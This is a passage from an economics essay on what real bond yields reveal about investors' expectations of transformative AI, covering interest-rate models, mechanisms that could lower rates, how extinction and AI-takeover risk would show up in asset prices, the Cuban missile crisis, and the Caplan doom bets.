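In their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues went in the other direction, converting a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into a yield. Cotra estimates when computers will match the computing power of the human brain. In their smoothed version of her forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives is 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, or about 63% over thirty years. They assume that if it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible.

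The difference is 3.1 points. The short formula gives 3.3 points for the same 63%, slightly more because it ignores the value that payments keep when a boom begins just before they are due. The split between boom and extinction has little effect on the predicted rate, which rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that arrival means extinction goes from zero to 100%.

The actual yield was 1.6%, below the model's baseline. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an impossible probability of −43%. Chow and colleagues avoided this by using the difference between the two predicted rates rather than their levels. Cotra's forecast would be consistent with a 1.6% yield only if the baseline were about −1.5%, which is hard to defend, so the calculation is good evidence that investors didn't share the forecast.

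The yield is much weaker evidence against longer timelines. In the same model, a 20% chance of arrival by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, which would fit a baseline of 0.5%, not far below the 2010s average. The choice of baseline can even reverse the conclusion. The 30-year yield began 2022 at −0.4%, and by the end of the year, someone using that as the baseline would have calculated a 45% chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were a much more plausible explanation for the rise.

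Several other steps are open to dispute:

- The essay finds that a 50% chance of arrival by 2032 would raise the 30-year rate by 6.5 points. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same after 2032. If investors thought that AI would either arrive within ten years or stall for good, the short formula would add only 2.3 points to the 30-year yield. The 10-year yield would be the better test.
- Growth of 30% is an extreme assumption. With 10% growth after arrival, the increase under Cotra's forecast is about two points instead of three.
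- The alternatives to transformative AI are mostly comfortable. Chow and colleagues did test a 20% chance of economic stagnation by 2053, which reduced the increase to 2.1 points. A worse outcome would matter far more. At γ = 1, a 7% chance that investors end up with a tenth of their normal consumption cancels the entire effect of a 63% chance of arrival, because each dollar would be worth ten times as much to them. Few investors probably expect anything that bad, but a low yield can't rule it out.
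- The comparison uses raw TIPS yields, with no deduction for term or liquidity premiums.

### Mistakes that spoil the estimate

Using an ordinary Treasury yield instead of a real one can inflate the estimate several times over. Suppose an ordinary 10-year Treasury bond yields 5%. With a 2% baseline, the formula gives a 26% chance of transformative AI within ten years. If 2.5 points of the yield are expected inflation, the correct answer is 5%. The error becomes obvious when the same calculation with TIPS gives a much lower probability, or when the estimate jumps after an inflation report. Chow and colleagues mention a smaller flaw in TIPS. The Treasury repays at least the original principal even if prices fall, so investors who expected AI to make goods much cheaper would accept a lower TIPS yield.

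If the formula ignores the term premium, its probabilities change even when nothing has happened in AI. The 10-year premium rose by about three quarters of a point between September 2024 and January 2025, which would have raised the formula's probability of arrival within a decade by as much as seven percentage points. Default risk has a similar effect. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, suggest that the risk of the government not paying in full may have returned since the pandemic. A default chance of 0.5% a year, with nothing recovered, would add half a point to the yield. On a 30-year bond, the formula would convert that half point into a 14% chance of transformative AI. One way to check for default risk is to see whether insurance against a US default became more expensive as the yield rose.

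Some estimates use the wrong maturity. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. But investors certain that AGI would arrive in 2040 would have little reason to demand a higher rate on a loan that ended in 2024. The paper also gives the 30-year rate, 1.6%, which is the relevant one.

The hardest mistake to notice is treating one scenario as if it represented all of them, because the arithmetic looks fine. The mistake becomes apparent only when someone puts the same belief into another model. In Maresca's 2025 model, households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and ordinary forecasts of its arrival raise one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. In Maresca's later model, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces, yields are slightly lower at every maturity, so a yield above the baseline isn't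 evidence of transformative AI.

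## Checking whether AI could lower interest rates instead

The conversion from yields to probabilities has so far assumed that AI raises interest rates. Interest rates balance how much people want to lend against how much others want to borrow, so AI's effect on them depends on who gains from it, what they can buy and how much they save. The assumption needed checking once economists found that bond yields tend to fall around the release of new AI models. If AI can lower rates, a low yield might mean either that investors expect nothing unusual or that they expect the kind of boom that lowers rates.

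### Borrowing to build

AI companies need data centres, chips and power stations long before these earn any money, so they borrow. Unless other people save more, interest rates rise until some other borrowers decide not to borrow. By early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), Meta, Oracle and other technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt that year. In May, 30-year Treasury yields jumped to their highest level since 2007, which analysts blamed partly on the building boom and partly on inflation fears and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve.

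This borrowing can raise yields in two ways. It increases demand for capital, which raises the real short-term rates that investors expect. It also increases the supply of long-term debt, and investors want a higher term premium to absorb it. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, a Dallas Fed paper by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), focuses on the second effect. It cites long-term corporate bonds, floating-rate loans that borrowers convert into fixed-rate ones, and AI borrowers crowding out financial companies. An estimate of the natural rate that strips out the term premium would miss this second effect.

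Investment demand is weak evidence about transformative AI. A company borrows to build a data centre if it expects the centre to pay for itself, and an ordinary technology boom would be enough to make that happen. Good news can even reduce borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi cite the economist Raj Chetty (2007), in whose work firms that can't undo an investment wait when the future is promising but uncertain. The borrowing in 2026 suggests that technology companies aren't waiting.

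### Competing for a share of AI labour

In Maresca's 2025 model, AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% and takes over all human work. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that own more capital when AI arrives get control of more of them. A household's share of AI labour is proportional to

(own capital / average capital)^λ

A household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour at λ = 1 and 21% more at λ = 2. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, and only the consumption-smoothing effect remains.

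Households therefore want capital both for what it earns now and for the AI labour it will bring them later. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up the second benefit, because loans don't count towards the share. Everyone would rather borrow to buy capital than lend, so the interest rate on loans rises until lending is equally attractive:

interest rate = return on capital + strategic premium

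The premium increases with λ, with the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, and with the value of the wages at stake. The extra saving adds to the stock of machines and buildings, so the rental return on capital falls while the interest rate stays high. Because the households start out equal and save equally, none gains an advantage over the others.

The table shows first-year rates under Cotra's forecast and under one from the forecasting platform Metaculus that puts more weight on early arrival.

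| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Consumption smoothing alone hardly moves the one-year rate, because AI probably won't arrive within a year. Competition for capital more than triples that rate. Most of the increase comes from raising λ from 0 to 1, so whether wealth buys AI labour at all matters much more than how steeply the rewards favour the richest.

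The model probably overstates the size of the effect. Its households save about 80% of output at first, far more than people in any modern economy, and the resulting collapse in current spending is why the one-year rate is so high. Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour. If saving could build more of it, households would have less reason to compete for shares.

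Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumption that bonds don't count in the competition. If a Treasury bond helped its owner secure AI labour as much as a factory did, lending would carry the same strategic benefit as owning capital. The interest rate would then equal the return on capital again, and the extra saving would push both down.

### Saving for a bad outcome

Precautionary saving pulls in the opposite direction from expected growth, and the interest rate formula shows how much of it would be needed to hide an AI boom. Suppose investors raise their forecast of growth over the next twenty years from 2% to 20% a year. At γ = 1, this adds 18 points to the twenty-year rate. If they are also unsure what the lasting growth rate will be, with a standard deviation of σ, their uncertainty cancels the increase when

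½ × 20 × σ² = 0.18

which gives a σ of about 13 percentage points. Investors would find growth of 7% and growth of 33% about equally plausible, and the yield would look perfectly normal.

The bell curve behind the calculation has a spread of 13 points, which isn't absurd for an event without precedent, but it includes a 7% chance that consumption shrinks for twenty years. Those outcomes account for almost nine tenths of the bond's value, because money is worth so much to people who have become poor. If investors instead expected growth between 5% and 35%, with every rate in that range equally likely, uncertainty would lower the yield by only about 6 points. Precautionary saving can therefore hide a large boom mainly if people fear that AI will leave them worse off.

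Many people have reason to fear that, since AI could take their jobs. PIMCO argues that concentrated gains and an uncertain transition may lead people to save more as a precaution. It also cites research linking the long decline in the natural rate to labour's falling share of income. An asset manager's commentary is weaker evidence than a model with explicit assumptions, but the mechanism is standard.

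High expected growth and great uncertainty may well occur together. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that technology companies' heavy spending on AI and industry forecasts together imply both. Precautionary saving would then offset part of the effect of growth on yields. Greater uncertainty should also raise the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds. A higher premium helps distinguish this case from one in which investors simply expect little growth, since low expectations alone wouldn't raise it.

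### When the people who lose from AI buy the bonds

The formula treats everybody as one average investor, but in Maresca's 2026 model, some people live on their wages and can't buy risky assets. As AI makes their work less valuable, they put more money into safe assets, the only protection available to them. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca calling this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". These workers' savings push the safe rate down to near zero even though the economy is growing at 11% a year. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%.

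With impatience of 1% and γ = 1, a worker who expects to consume 1% less each year is willing to lend at an interest rate of zero, however fast the economy as a whole is growing.

Shareholders, by contrast, expect to be much richer and would like to borrow from these workers at interest rates close to zero, either to spend the money or to buy more shares. That borrowing would push the rate back up. The rate can therefore stay low only if something holds shareholders back, such as limits on borrowing or shares so risky that few people want to borrow to buy more.

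Maresca says that the 2025 and 2026 papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In both models, people save more because they expect AI to take over their work. The extra saving goes into capital in the first model and into safe assets in the second, so the interest rate moves in opposite directions. Real economies are somewhere in between. More than half of American households own some shares, usually through retirement accounts, and could use AI shares as a hedge against losing their jobs, but most own few. But wealthy investors and institutions hold large amounts of both shares and Treasury bonds, so workers worried about losing their jobs seem unlikely to set Treasury yields on their own.

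### When the gains go to people who save them

Rich people tend to save a larger part of each extra dollar than poor people do. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, builds a model around this fact. AI capital does work that people used to do, so income shifts from workers, who own no assets, to capital owners, whose wish to save grows with their wealth. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is

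R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If wealth then triples, the rate falls to 1%.

The economy can settle in a state with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, or in one with a lot of AI capital and a lower rate. It moves from the first state to the second only if investors overvalue capital for a while, because high share prices then encourage companies to build data centres. If investors notice their mistake after enough capital is in place, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the economy continues to the state with the lower rate. If they notice before then, the economy returns to the first state.

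In the July 2026 version of Caballero's model, investment demand raises the interest rate during the build-out, and the rate falls later. Andrews and Farboodi describe the model as a savings glut that lowers rates, and Caballero's earlier abstract also emphasised the fall in required returns, so the initial rise is easy to miss. Forward rates for the next few years should then be above the baseline and those for the distant future below it. A 30-year yield averages over both periods, so it might show almost no change.

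Caballero's numbers are illustrative, and the low rate comes after consumption has stopped growing. Before then, each extra percentage point of consumption growth in the model raises the interest rate by one point, as in the consumption-smoothing formula at γ = 1. The model is a good reason to doubt that rates would stay high forever after an AI boom, but it doesn't explain how they could stay low while consumption was growing at 20% a year.

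### Waiting for goods that do not exist yet

Consumption smoothing assumes that people who expect to be rich can borrow to enjoy some of their wealth early, but they can't use a loan today to buy a medical treatment that hasn't been invented. In models by Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024), growth widens the range of goods. Andrews and Farboodi include these among the models in which faster growth need not raise real yields.

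A simple version shows why. Suppose people divide their spending C equally among N different goods, and value each good less the more they have of it. An extra dollar is then worth (C/N)^(−γ), and the growth term in the interest rate formula becomes

γ × (growth of C − growth of N)

If spending grows by 20% a year and the range of goods by 15%, growth adds only 5 percentage points to the interest rate at γ = 1. Growth adds nothing if the two grow at the same pace, and it lowers the rate if the range of goods grows faster than spending.

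The January 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* includes a related objection from the economics writer Nicholas Decker. Growth makes goods better as well as more plentiful, as it did with televisions. If AI greatly improves goods without raising their price, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

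Better goods don't always have this effect. Suppose a television that is twice as good gives as much satisfaction as two old ones. A future dollar then buys twice as much, but people also have twice as much already, so they value each addition less. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and at γ = 2 the future dollar is worth half as much as before. Decker's conclusion holds if γ is below 1, or if AI satisfies wants that no quantity of today's goods can.

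Longer healthy life is the most convincing example of such a want. But earlier growth also brought new goods, including new medicines, and real interest rates in Chow and colleagues' cross-country data still tend to rise by about half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. For new goods to cancel growth's effect on rates, AI would probably have to expand people's choices more per point of growth than earlier technologies did.

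### Safer government debt

All these mechanisms assume that Treasury bonds are safe, but a yield can also fall because investors become more confident that the government can repay its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), argue that this could explain why good news about AI lowers yields. They treat government debt as a claim on future primary surpluses, which are tax revenues minus all spending except interest, and examine how faster growth would affect those surpluses.

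Their inputs come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how the federal budget responds to the economy. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The total deficit grows by $388 billion, which is less than the difference between those two amounts, probably because slower growth also lowers interest rates. Faster growth has the opposite effects on the budget.

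Tax revenue responds strongly to GDP because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because the cost of Medicare and Medicaid depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and Congress sets discretionary spending each year. Social Security responds slowly, because a new pensioner's benefit depends on past wages but later increases follow only prices. An extra 1% of GDP raises Social Security spending by about 0.25% within a decade and by about 0.81% after thirty years, when most recipients started collecting after the GDP increase.

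Lustig, Kung and Paron apply these responses to the CBO's 30-year budget projection. They discount the surpluses at Treasury yields plus a 2.6-point risk premium and let real interest rates rise with productivity growth. The table shows the resulting increase in the value of the debt, which is currently worth $32.1 trillion.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Increase if real rates rise too | Increase if rates stay the same |
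|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $1.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $6.5 trillion | $13.3 trillion |

With an extra half point of growth, federal debt reaches about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

The effect on yields is less clear, because the post gives two figures for the 0.1-point case, 70 and 101 basis points. An increase of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the value of the debt. A price rise of that size lowers the yield by about 70 basis points if the debt behaves like a single payment due in just under six years, and by 101 if the payment is due in four. The average maturity of Treasury debt is about six years, so the lower figure looks more plausible. Even a 70-point fall would be seven times as large as the 10-point increase from consumption smoothing at γ = 1.

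Such a large effect from such a small change should make readers cautious. The CBO projects deficits worth $12.5 trillion over the next thirty years, so the entire value of the debt depends on what the government does after 2055. If investors already assume that some future Congress will raise taxes enough to pay them, faster growth benefits taxpayers and doesn't change yields. Congress might also give away the extra revenue. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

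The post also gives inconsistent figures for how much revenue rises with each 1% of GDP growth, 1.07% in one place and 1.53% in another. If the lower figure is right, higher tax brackets contribute little, and most of the gain comes from assuming that spending will lag behind the economy for decades.

This mechanism is compatible with consumption smoothing. Of the 101 basis points in the larger estimate, 39 come from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield, the return investors give up because Treasury bonds are safe and easy to sell. None comes from lower expected real short rates. A TIPS yield would fall by at most the sum of the last two amounts, and an estimate of the natural rate that removed premiums might not fall at all.

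The fall in yields from safer debt is also limited. The ten-year term premium was 1.31 points in November 2026, and once investors regard the debt as perfectly safe, more growth can't make it any safer. Safer debt could hide the effect of a moderate boom on yields, but not the 18 points the formula predicts for growth of 20%.

### Cheaper goods and the Federal Reserve

Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while Miran and Warsh think it will allow the Federal Reserve to keep rates lower. Part of the disagreement is about inflation. Warsh calls AI "structurally disinflationary" and said in 2025 that it would "make almost everything cost less". If inflation is 3% and the Fed's policy rate is 4%, the real policy rate is 1%. If AI then reduces inflation to 2%, the Fed can cut its rate to 3% without changing the real rate. Ordinary bond yields would probably fall, but beliefs about growth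 affect real yields.

Miran and Warsh also think that the Fed can keep the real rate itself lower for some time. Christensen and Rudebusch note that this effectively implies a lower natural rate. A lower natural rate requires capacity to grow faster than demand, but Barr expects strong demand from companies and households.

Barr's view fits the early stage better, because a data centre uses steel, electricity and construction workers before it produces anything. According to Blockworks, Warsh similarly expects the building boom to raise measured prices over the next year. Later, the effect on interest rates depends largely on who receives the gains. If they go mostly to owners who save them, as in Caballero's model, demand could fall behind capacity and real rates could stay low. Broad wage increases would make Barr's view more likely to be right.

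A temporary period of easier policy would barely lower long-term real yields. If the Fed kept the real policy rate one percentage point lower for two years, the 10-year real yield would fall by about 0.2 points and the 30-year yield by less than 0.1. Forward rates for the 2040s wouldn't change.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Precautionary saving, fear among wage earners and new goods are the mechanisms that could keep real yields low despite a very large AI boom. The first two should also raise the equity premium, so a low real yield is stronger evidence against a boom when the premium is also low. New goods are harder to rule out because their effect might not show up in any asset price.

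| Mechanism | Effect on real yields | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption smoothing | Up | Long-term real yields rise more than short-term ones, and households save less |
| Investment demand | Up | Yields rise along with corporate borrowing, even if growth forecasts don't change |
| Competition for capital, in Maresca's 2025 model | Up | One-year rates and saving both jump while the return on capital falls |
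| Precautionary saving | Down | The equity premium rises, and people of all incomes save more |
| Wage earners buying safe assets, in Maresca's 2026 model | Down | Wage earners expect to become poorer and save more, while shareholders' spending and the equity premium rise |
| Gains going to rich savers, in Caballero's model | Up, then down | Forward rates rise for the next few years and fall for the distant future |
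| New goods | Unchanged or down | People save more for future purchases, with no rise in the equity premium |
| Safer government debt | Down | Treasury yields fall relative to those of top-rated companies, and insurance against a US default gets cheaper |
| Disinflation | Little change at long maturities | Breakeven inflation falls while long-term TIPS yields barely move |

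## Allowing for outcomes in which no asset pays: extinction and AI takeover

A bet on human extinction pays off only if other investors come to expect extinction before it happens. By contrast, an investor who correctly thinks a company will do better than others expect can buy its shares and collect the dividends, even if nobody else ever agrees. Suppose a trader in 2030 is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2035, and sells borrowed 30-year Treasury bonds in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If other investors become alarmed in 2033, bond prices fall and the trader has two years to spend the profit. If they never do, prices don't fall and the trader earns nothing. Insurance wouldn't help either, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it.

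Chow and colleagues accept this in their 2023 essay. They use "foom risk", from a slang word for a sudden leap in AI abilities, to mean the risk that the world might end overnight, before the market could correct itself. They think this risk is a good reason to avoid trading only for someone who both expects such a leap and doubts that markets absorb information well. Short timelines may give traders weak incentives even when nobody expects to die, though extinction is the extreme case.

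### Relative prices leave extinction out

Suppose a safe bond and a claim on a share index both pay out in ten years. The bond costs $80 today and pays $100 whether the economy does well or badly. The share claim costs $70 and pays $150 if the economy does well or $50 if it does badly. If investors come to believe that there is a 20% chance of extinction within the ten years, but their expectations for the economy if humanity survives stay the same, each claim loses a fifth of its value because neither pays after extinction. The bond then costs $64 and the share claim $56, so the share claim still costs 87.5% as much as the bond.

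Andrews and Farboodi prove this for any two assets, A and B, that pay on the same date:

price of A / price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] / E[M × B | M > 0]

The stochastic discount factor M is zero after extinction, and the averages on the right cover only futures in which it is above zero. Finance theory usually rules out a discount factor of zero because a claim that paid only in futures where M is zero would be free, so investors could get a chance of payment for nothing. This objection doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be alive to benefit from the payment.

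If the ratio moves, investors have changed their minds about futures in which people survive, but they may have become much more afraid of extinction without moving it. Andrews and Farboodi apply this test to bond yields around the release of new AI models.

In the example, the price of future money in terms of today's money does change, as the bond's yield rises from 2.3% to 4.6%. Claims that pay at different dates also change in price relative to each other. A 2% yearly chance of extinction lowers the present value of a payment due in two years by about 4%, and that of a payment due in thirty years by about 45%. If any market price reflects fear of extinction, it should be the interest rate.

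### Would people save less?

Interest rates could still reflect extinction risk because a borrower, unlike a trader, gets to spend the money first and so benefits even if the market never agrees. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. The person would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. If enough people borrowed more or saved less for this reason, interest rates would rise.

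Critics reply that hardly anybody behaves this way. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. The gains from spending more before the expected end are small. Suppose someone has $4 million to spend over forty years, earns no interest and has a risk aversion coefficient of 1. If the world is certain to survive, the best plan is to spend $100,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance that it ends in ten years, the best plan is to spend about $108,000 a year until then and $97,000 a year afterwards. Switching to this plan is worth as much as a 0.1% increase in spending every year, which few people would notice. If the chance is 50%, the best plan is $160,000 a year and then $80,000, and switching is still worth less than a 6% increase.

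Most of the defenders' evidence that people do respond concerns individual risks of death. Besides the studies of AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite an experiment in Malawi in which researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. The participants then invested more in farming and livestock. In a US survey, people with gloomier views of their own survival also saved less, even after the researchers controlled for income and attitudes to risk. Extinction should have a stronger effect than an individual death, because it also removes the reason to save for one's children. But much of the evidence concerns education, and someone who drops out of college because they expect to die early may put the money into other assets instead of spending it.

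Research on the Cold War is more relevant. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, reports that Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. Chow and colleagues' essay describes the finding the same way, but their later paper reverses it, probably by mistake. Russett and Slemrod surveyed only 431 Americans, and Chow and colleagues warn in their essay that such studies have severe limitations.

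Investors who look ahead could move interest rates even if households ignored the danger, but this argument is stronger for a boom than for extinction. A fund manager who foresees a boom can sell bonds and profit when growth picks up and yields rise. One who foresees extinction can profit only if other people become afraid before it happens, so the argument still depends on ordinary savers.

Fear of extinction can raise interest rates even if people can't borrow more, because they can still save less. This answers the objection that banks, which want collateral or a steady income, won't lend large sums to people who plan to spend everything by 2035. In the models with borrowing limits that Chow and colleagues review, the interest rate depends on the people who most want to save, and a higher chance of extinction raises it by as much as it would without the limits. This result assumes that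 those people share the fear. If only a minority does, its members can spend their own savings but can do little more without credit, and other people's savings will keep rates low.

One objection borrows the idea of "playing to your outs" from card games. A player who can win only if a particular card comes up should play as if it will, because otherwise they lose whatever they do. By the same logic, people who face possible extinction should plan for the futures in which they survive, and in those futures they will be poorer if they borrowed to spend more beforehand.

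The interest rate formula already accounts for survival, since it counts only futures in which people are alive to spend their money. But a card game pays only at the end, while a family enjoys this summer's holiday whether or not the world ends next year. Its savings will be useful next year only if the world survives. The argument for planning only for survival is stronger for people who already have everything they want, or who expect to need money badly if they survive, perhaps because AI has taken their jobs. People who care more about preventing extinction than about holidays could borrow to pay for AI safety research, which Chow and colleagues call "impatient philanthropy". That borrowing would also move spending into the present and push rates up.

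The theory therefore holds, but it relies on millions of people making an adjustment that benefits each of them little, so low yields are weaker evidence against fear of extinction than against hopes of a boom. Even if everybody adjusted perfectly, moderate fears would be hard to detect. A 10% chance of extinction over thirty years adds only 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield, much less than the uncertainty about the baseline rate.

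### When people survive but their assets may not

An AI takeover might leave people alive without enforceable claims to anything. The discount factor wouldn't be zero in that case. Survivors would probably be poor and would value an extra dollar highly, but their bonds might not pay. By contrast, the risk of an ordinary economic disaster lowers bond yields. Shares collapse in such a disaster but bonds mostly keep paying, so investors accept a low return on bonds as a kind of insurance. Robert Barro (2006) used the wars and depressions of the twentieth century to argue that rare disasters explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Extinction can't explain that gap, as Chow and colleagues point out, because it wipes out both.

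The table applies these cases to the $80 bond. Each row has a 20% chance of the event within ten years. In a disaster, an extra dollar is worth three times as much as in normal times, which implies a fall in consumption of about 42% if the risk aversion coefficient is 2.

| Event with a 20% chance | Bond price | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | 2.3% |
| Extinction | $64 | 4.6% |
| Disaster, bond pays in full | $112 | −1.1% |
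| Disaster, bond pays half | $88 | 1.3% |
| Disaster, bond pays nothing | $64 | 4.6% |
| Abundance, where a dollar is worth a tenth as much | $66 | 4.3% |

In this example, the risk of a disaster lowers the bond's yield if the bond would still pay more than a third of what it promised, and raises the yield if it would pay less. Investors who were very afraid of AI could therefore push Treasury yields up or down, depending on whether they expected the US government to keep paying its debts.

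The risk of a takeover in which bonds pay nothing has the same effect on this bond as the risk of extinction, but it would also raise the prices of assets such as gold or farmland relative to bonds, because these might keep their value without courts or governments. The risk of extinction would not do this, because no asset keeps its value after extinction.

Heavy taxation would be a milder loss for investors than extinction or AI takeover. A tax on all financial wealth would make bonds less attractive, as it would other financial assets. Taxing or nationalising AI companies would hurt their shareholders but could make government bonds safer. AI companies' share prices might then fall because investors expected AI to be so valuable that governments would seize it.

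Abundance leaves property rights intact but makes them less important. A trader who bet on it would collect the winnings but have little need for them. The winnings would be worthless only if everyone could consume without limit, but land and social status would presumably stay scarce.

Conquest is the nearest historical parallel to a takeover. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) cites research by Jędrzej Białkowski and Ehud Ronn on Poland and France, whose survival as sovereign states was in doubt at the start of the Second World War. The two countries' main share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks. Białkowski and Ronn think investors underreacted at first and learned later. Shareholders may also have expected to keep their property under occupation, which would be a riskier assumption in an AI takeover.

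### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and said he wouldn't shrink from the risk of nuclear war. US shares fell 2.63% the next day, according to Finer, and Treasury yields barely moved. Shares had fallen 6.95% on one day that May. Some traders did prepare for war, but for one that people would survive. Time (1962) reported that gold reached its highest price of the year in London and that speculators bid up sugar, grain and copper because they expected shortages.

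Finer tested whether investors treated companies differently depending on how nuclear war would affect them. He compared firms headquartered in the ten most populous metropolitan areas, which both government experts and the public saw as likely targets, with firms elsewhere. Shares in the big-city firms fell by 0.73 percentage points more on the day after the address, and by 0.99 points more among the larger half of the 601 firms. When Finer randomly reassigned firms to cities 1,000 times, he rarely found a gap that large. The gap mostly closed as the Soviet Union removed the missiles.

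Investors could thus price a catastrophe that had never happened, at least in relative terms. This made sense because they expected that people would be left to own the surviving companies. In a 1963 survey, most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, although most put their own chance of surviving one at no better than even.

The reaction of bonds is harder to interpret. Finer estimates from opinion polls and earlier crises that a crisis of this kind had a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. If investors had equated war with extinction and seen a 9% chance of it within four weeks, the annualised yield on a four-week Treasury bill should have risen by more than 120 percentage points. Even a 0.1% chance would have added 1.3 points. But investors who expected the country to honour its debts even if war ruined it would have wanted more Treasury bills, and their demand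 could have offset the rise in yields.

Investors may also not have been very afraid. Burdekin and Siklos conclude that markets saw only a very small risk of nuclear war, and cite a Gallup poll in which 5% of people saw a danger of war. But that poll dates from February 1963, when the crisis was over. Burdekin and Siklos also question whether a stock market can price anything as final as annihilation. The historian Niall Ferguson suggests that investors either couldn't grasp the consequences or saw no point in acting on them. The gap between big-city firms and others is evidence that investors grasped the consequences at least partly.

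Finer's own model can match the polls to the fall in share prices only if investors were unusually tolerant of risk. It requires a risk aversion coefficient of 2 if nuclear war would have halved survivors' consumption, or 1.41 if it would have cut consumption by 90%, while studies of disaster risk typically use 3 or more. The alternatives are that investors underreacted or that the polls don't reflect what investors believed.

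The crisis is better evidence about a survivable AI catastrophe than about extinction from AI. It also lasted only four weeks, which gave households little time to change how much they saved. A fear that built up over ten years might affect interest rates more.

### Bets in which the optimist pays first

In an ordinary bet on extinction, the pessimist could never collect if they won. Instead, the optimist can pay the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist pays back more later if the world still exists.

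In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that escapes human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are living on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would still win if AI took over but left survivors there.

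Doubling money in thirteen years is a real return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The chance of doom, P, at which the bet is fair depends on the interest rate r that both sides could get elsewhere:

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200 × (1 − P)

P is 50% when r is zero, 43% when r is 1%, 35% when r is 2%, and zero when r is 5.5%. A pessimist who would otherwise have to borrow at 10% should accept the deal even without any fear of AI. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point in the comments, asking how the bet differed from any other loan. The optimist also takes the risk that the pessimist will forget, go bankrupt or refuse to pay, which makes the bet fair at a lower P.

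Yudkowsky said he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world, because Caplan had won all of his bets while he had lost two worth thousands of dollars in 2016. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view, so we can't conclude from it that he put the chance of doom above 43%.

Caplan made a second bet in 2026, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Because the money doubles in less than four years, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year. If the real interest rate elsewhere is 2.5%, the bet is fair when P is about 45%. That is close to the figure for the 2017 bet, but the 2026 bet covers less than a third as much time, so it is fair only if the yearly chance of doom is much higher.

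Both bets are tiny. A large one would need some guarantee that the pessimist could repay, such as a house as collateral, but the pessimist is supposed to spend the money. Someone who already owns a house could sell it and spend the proceeds without betting against an optimist.

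## Judging whether traders would correct a wrong price

For long-term yields to reflect news about AI, people who understand the news have to trade bonds on a large scale, because bets of a few hundred dollars between acquaintances have no effect on interest rates. These traders also have to expect to make money and keep their positions until other investors agree with them. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

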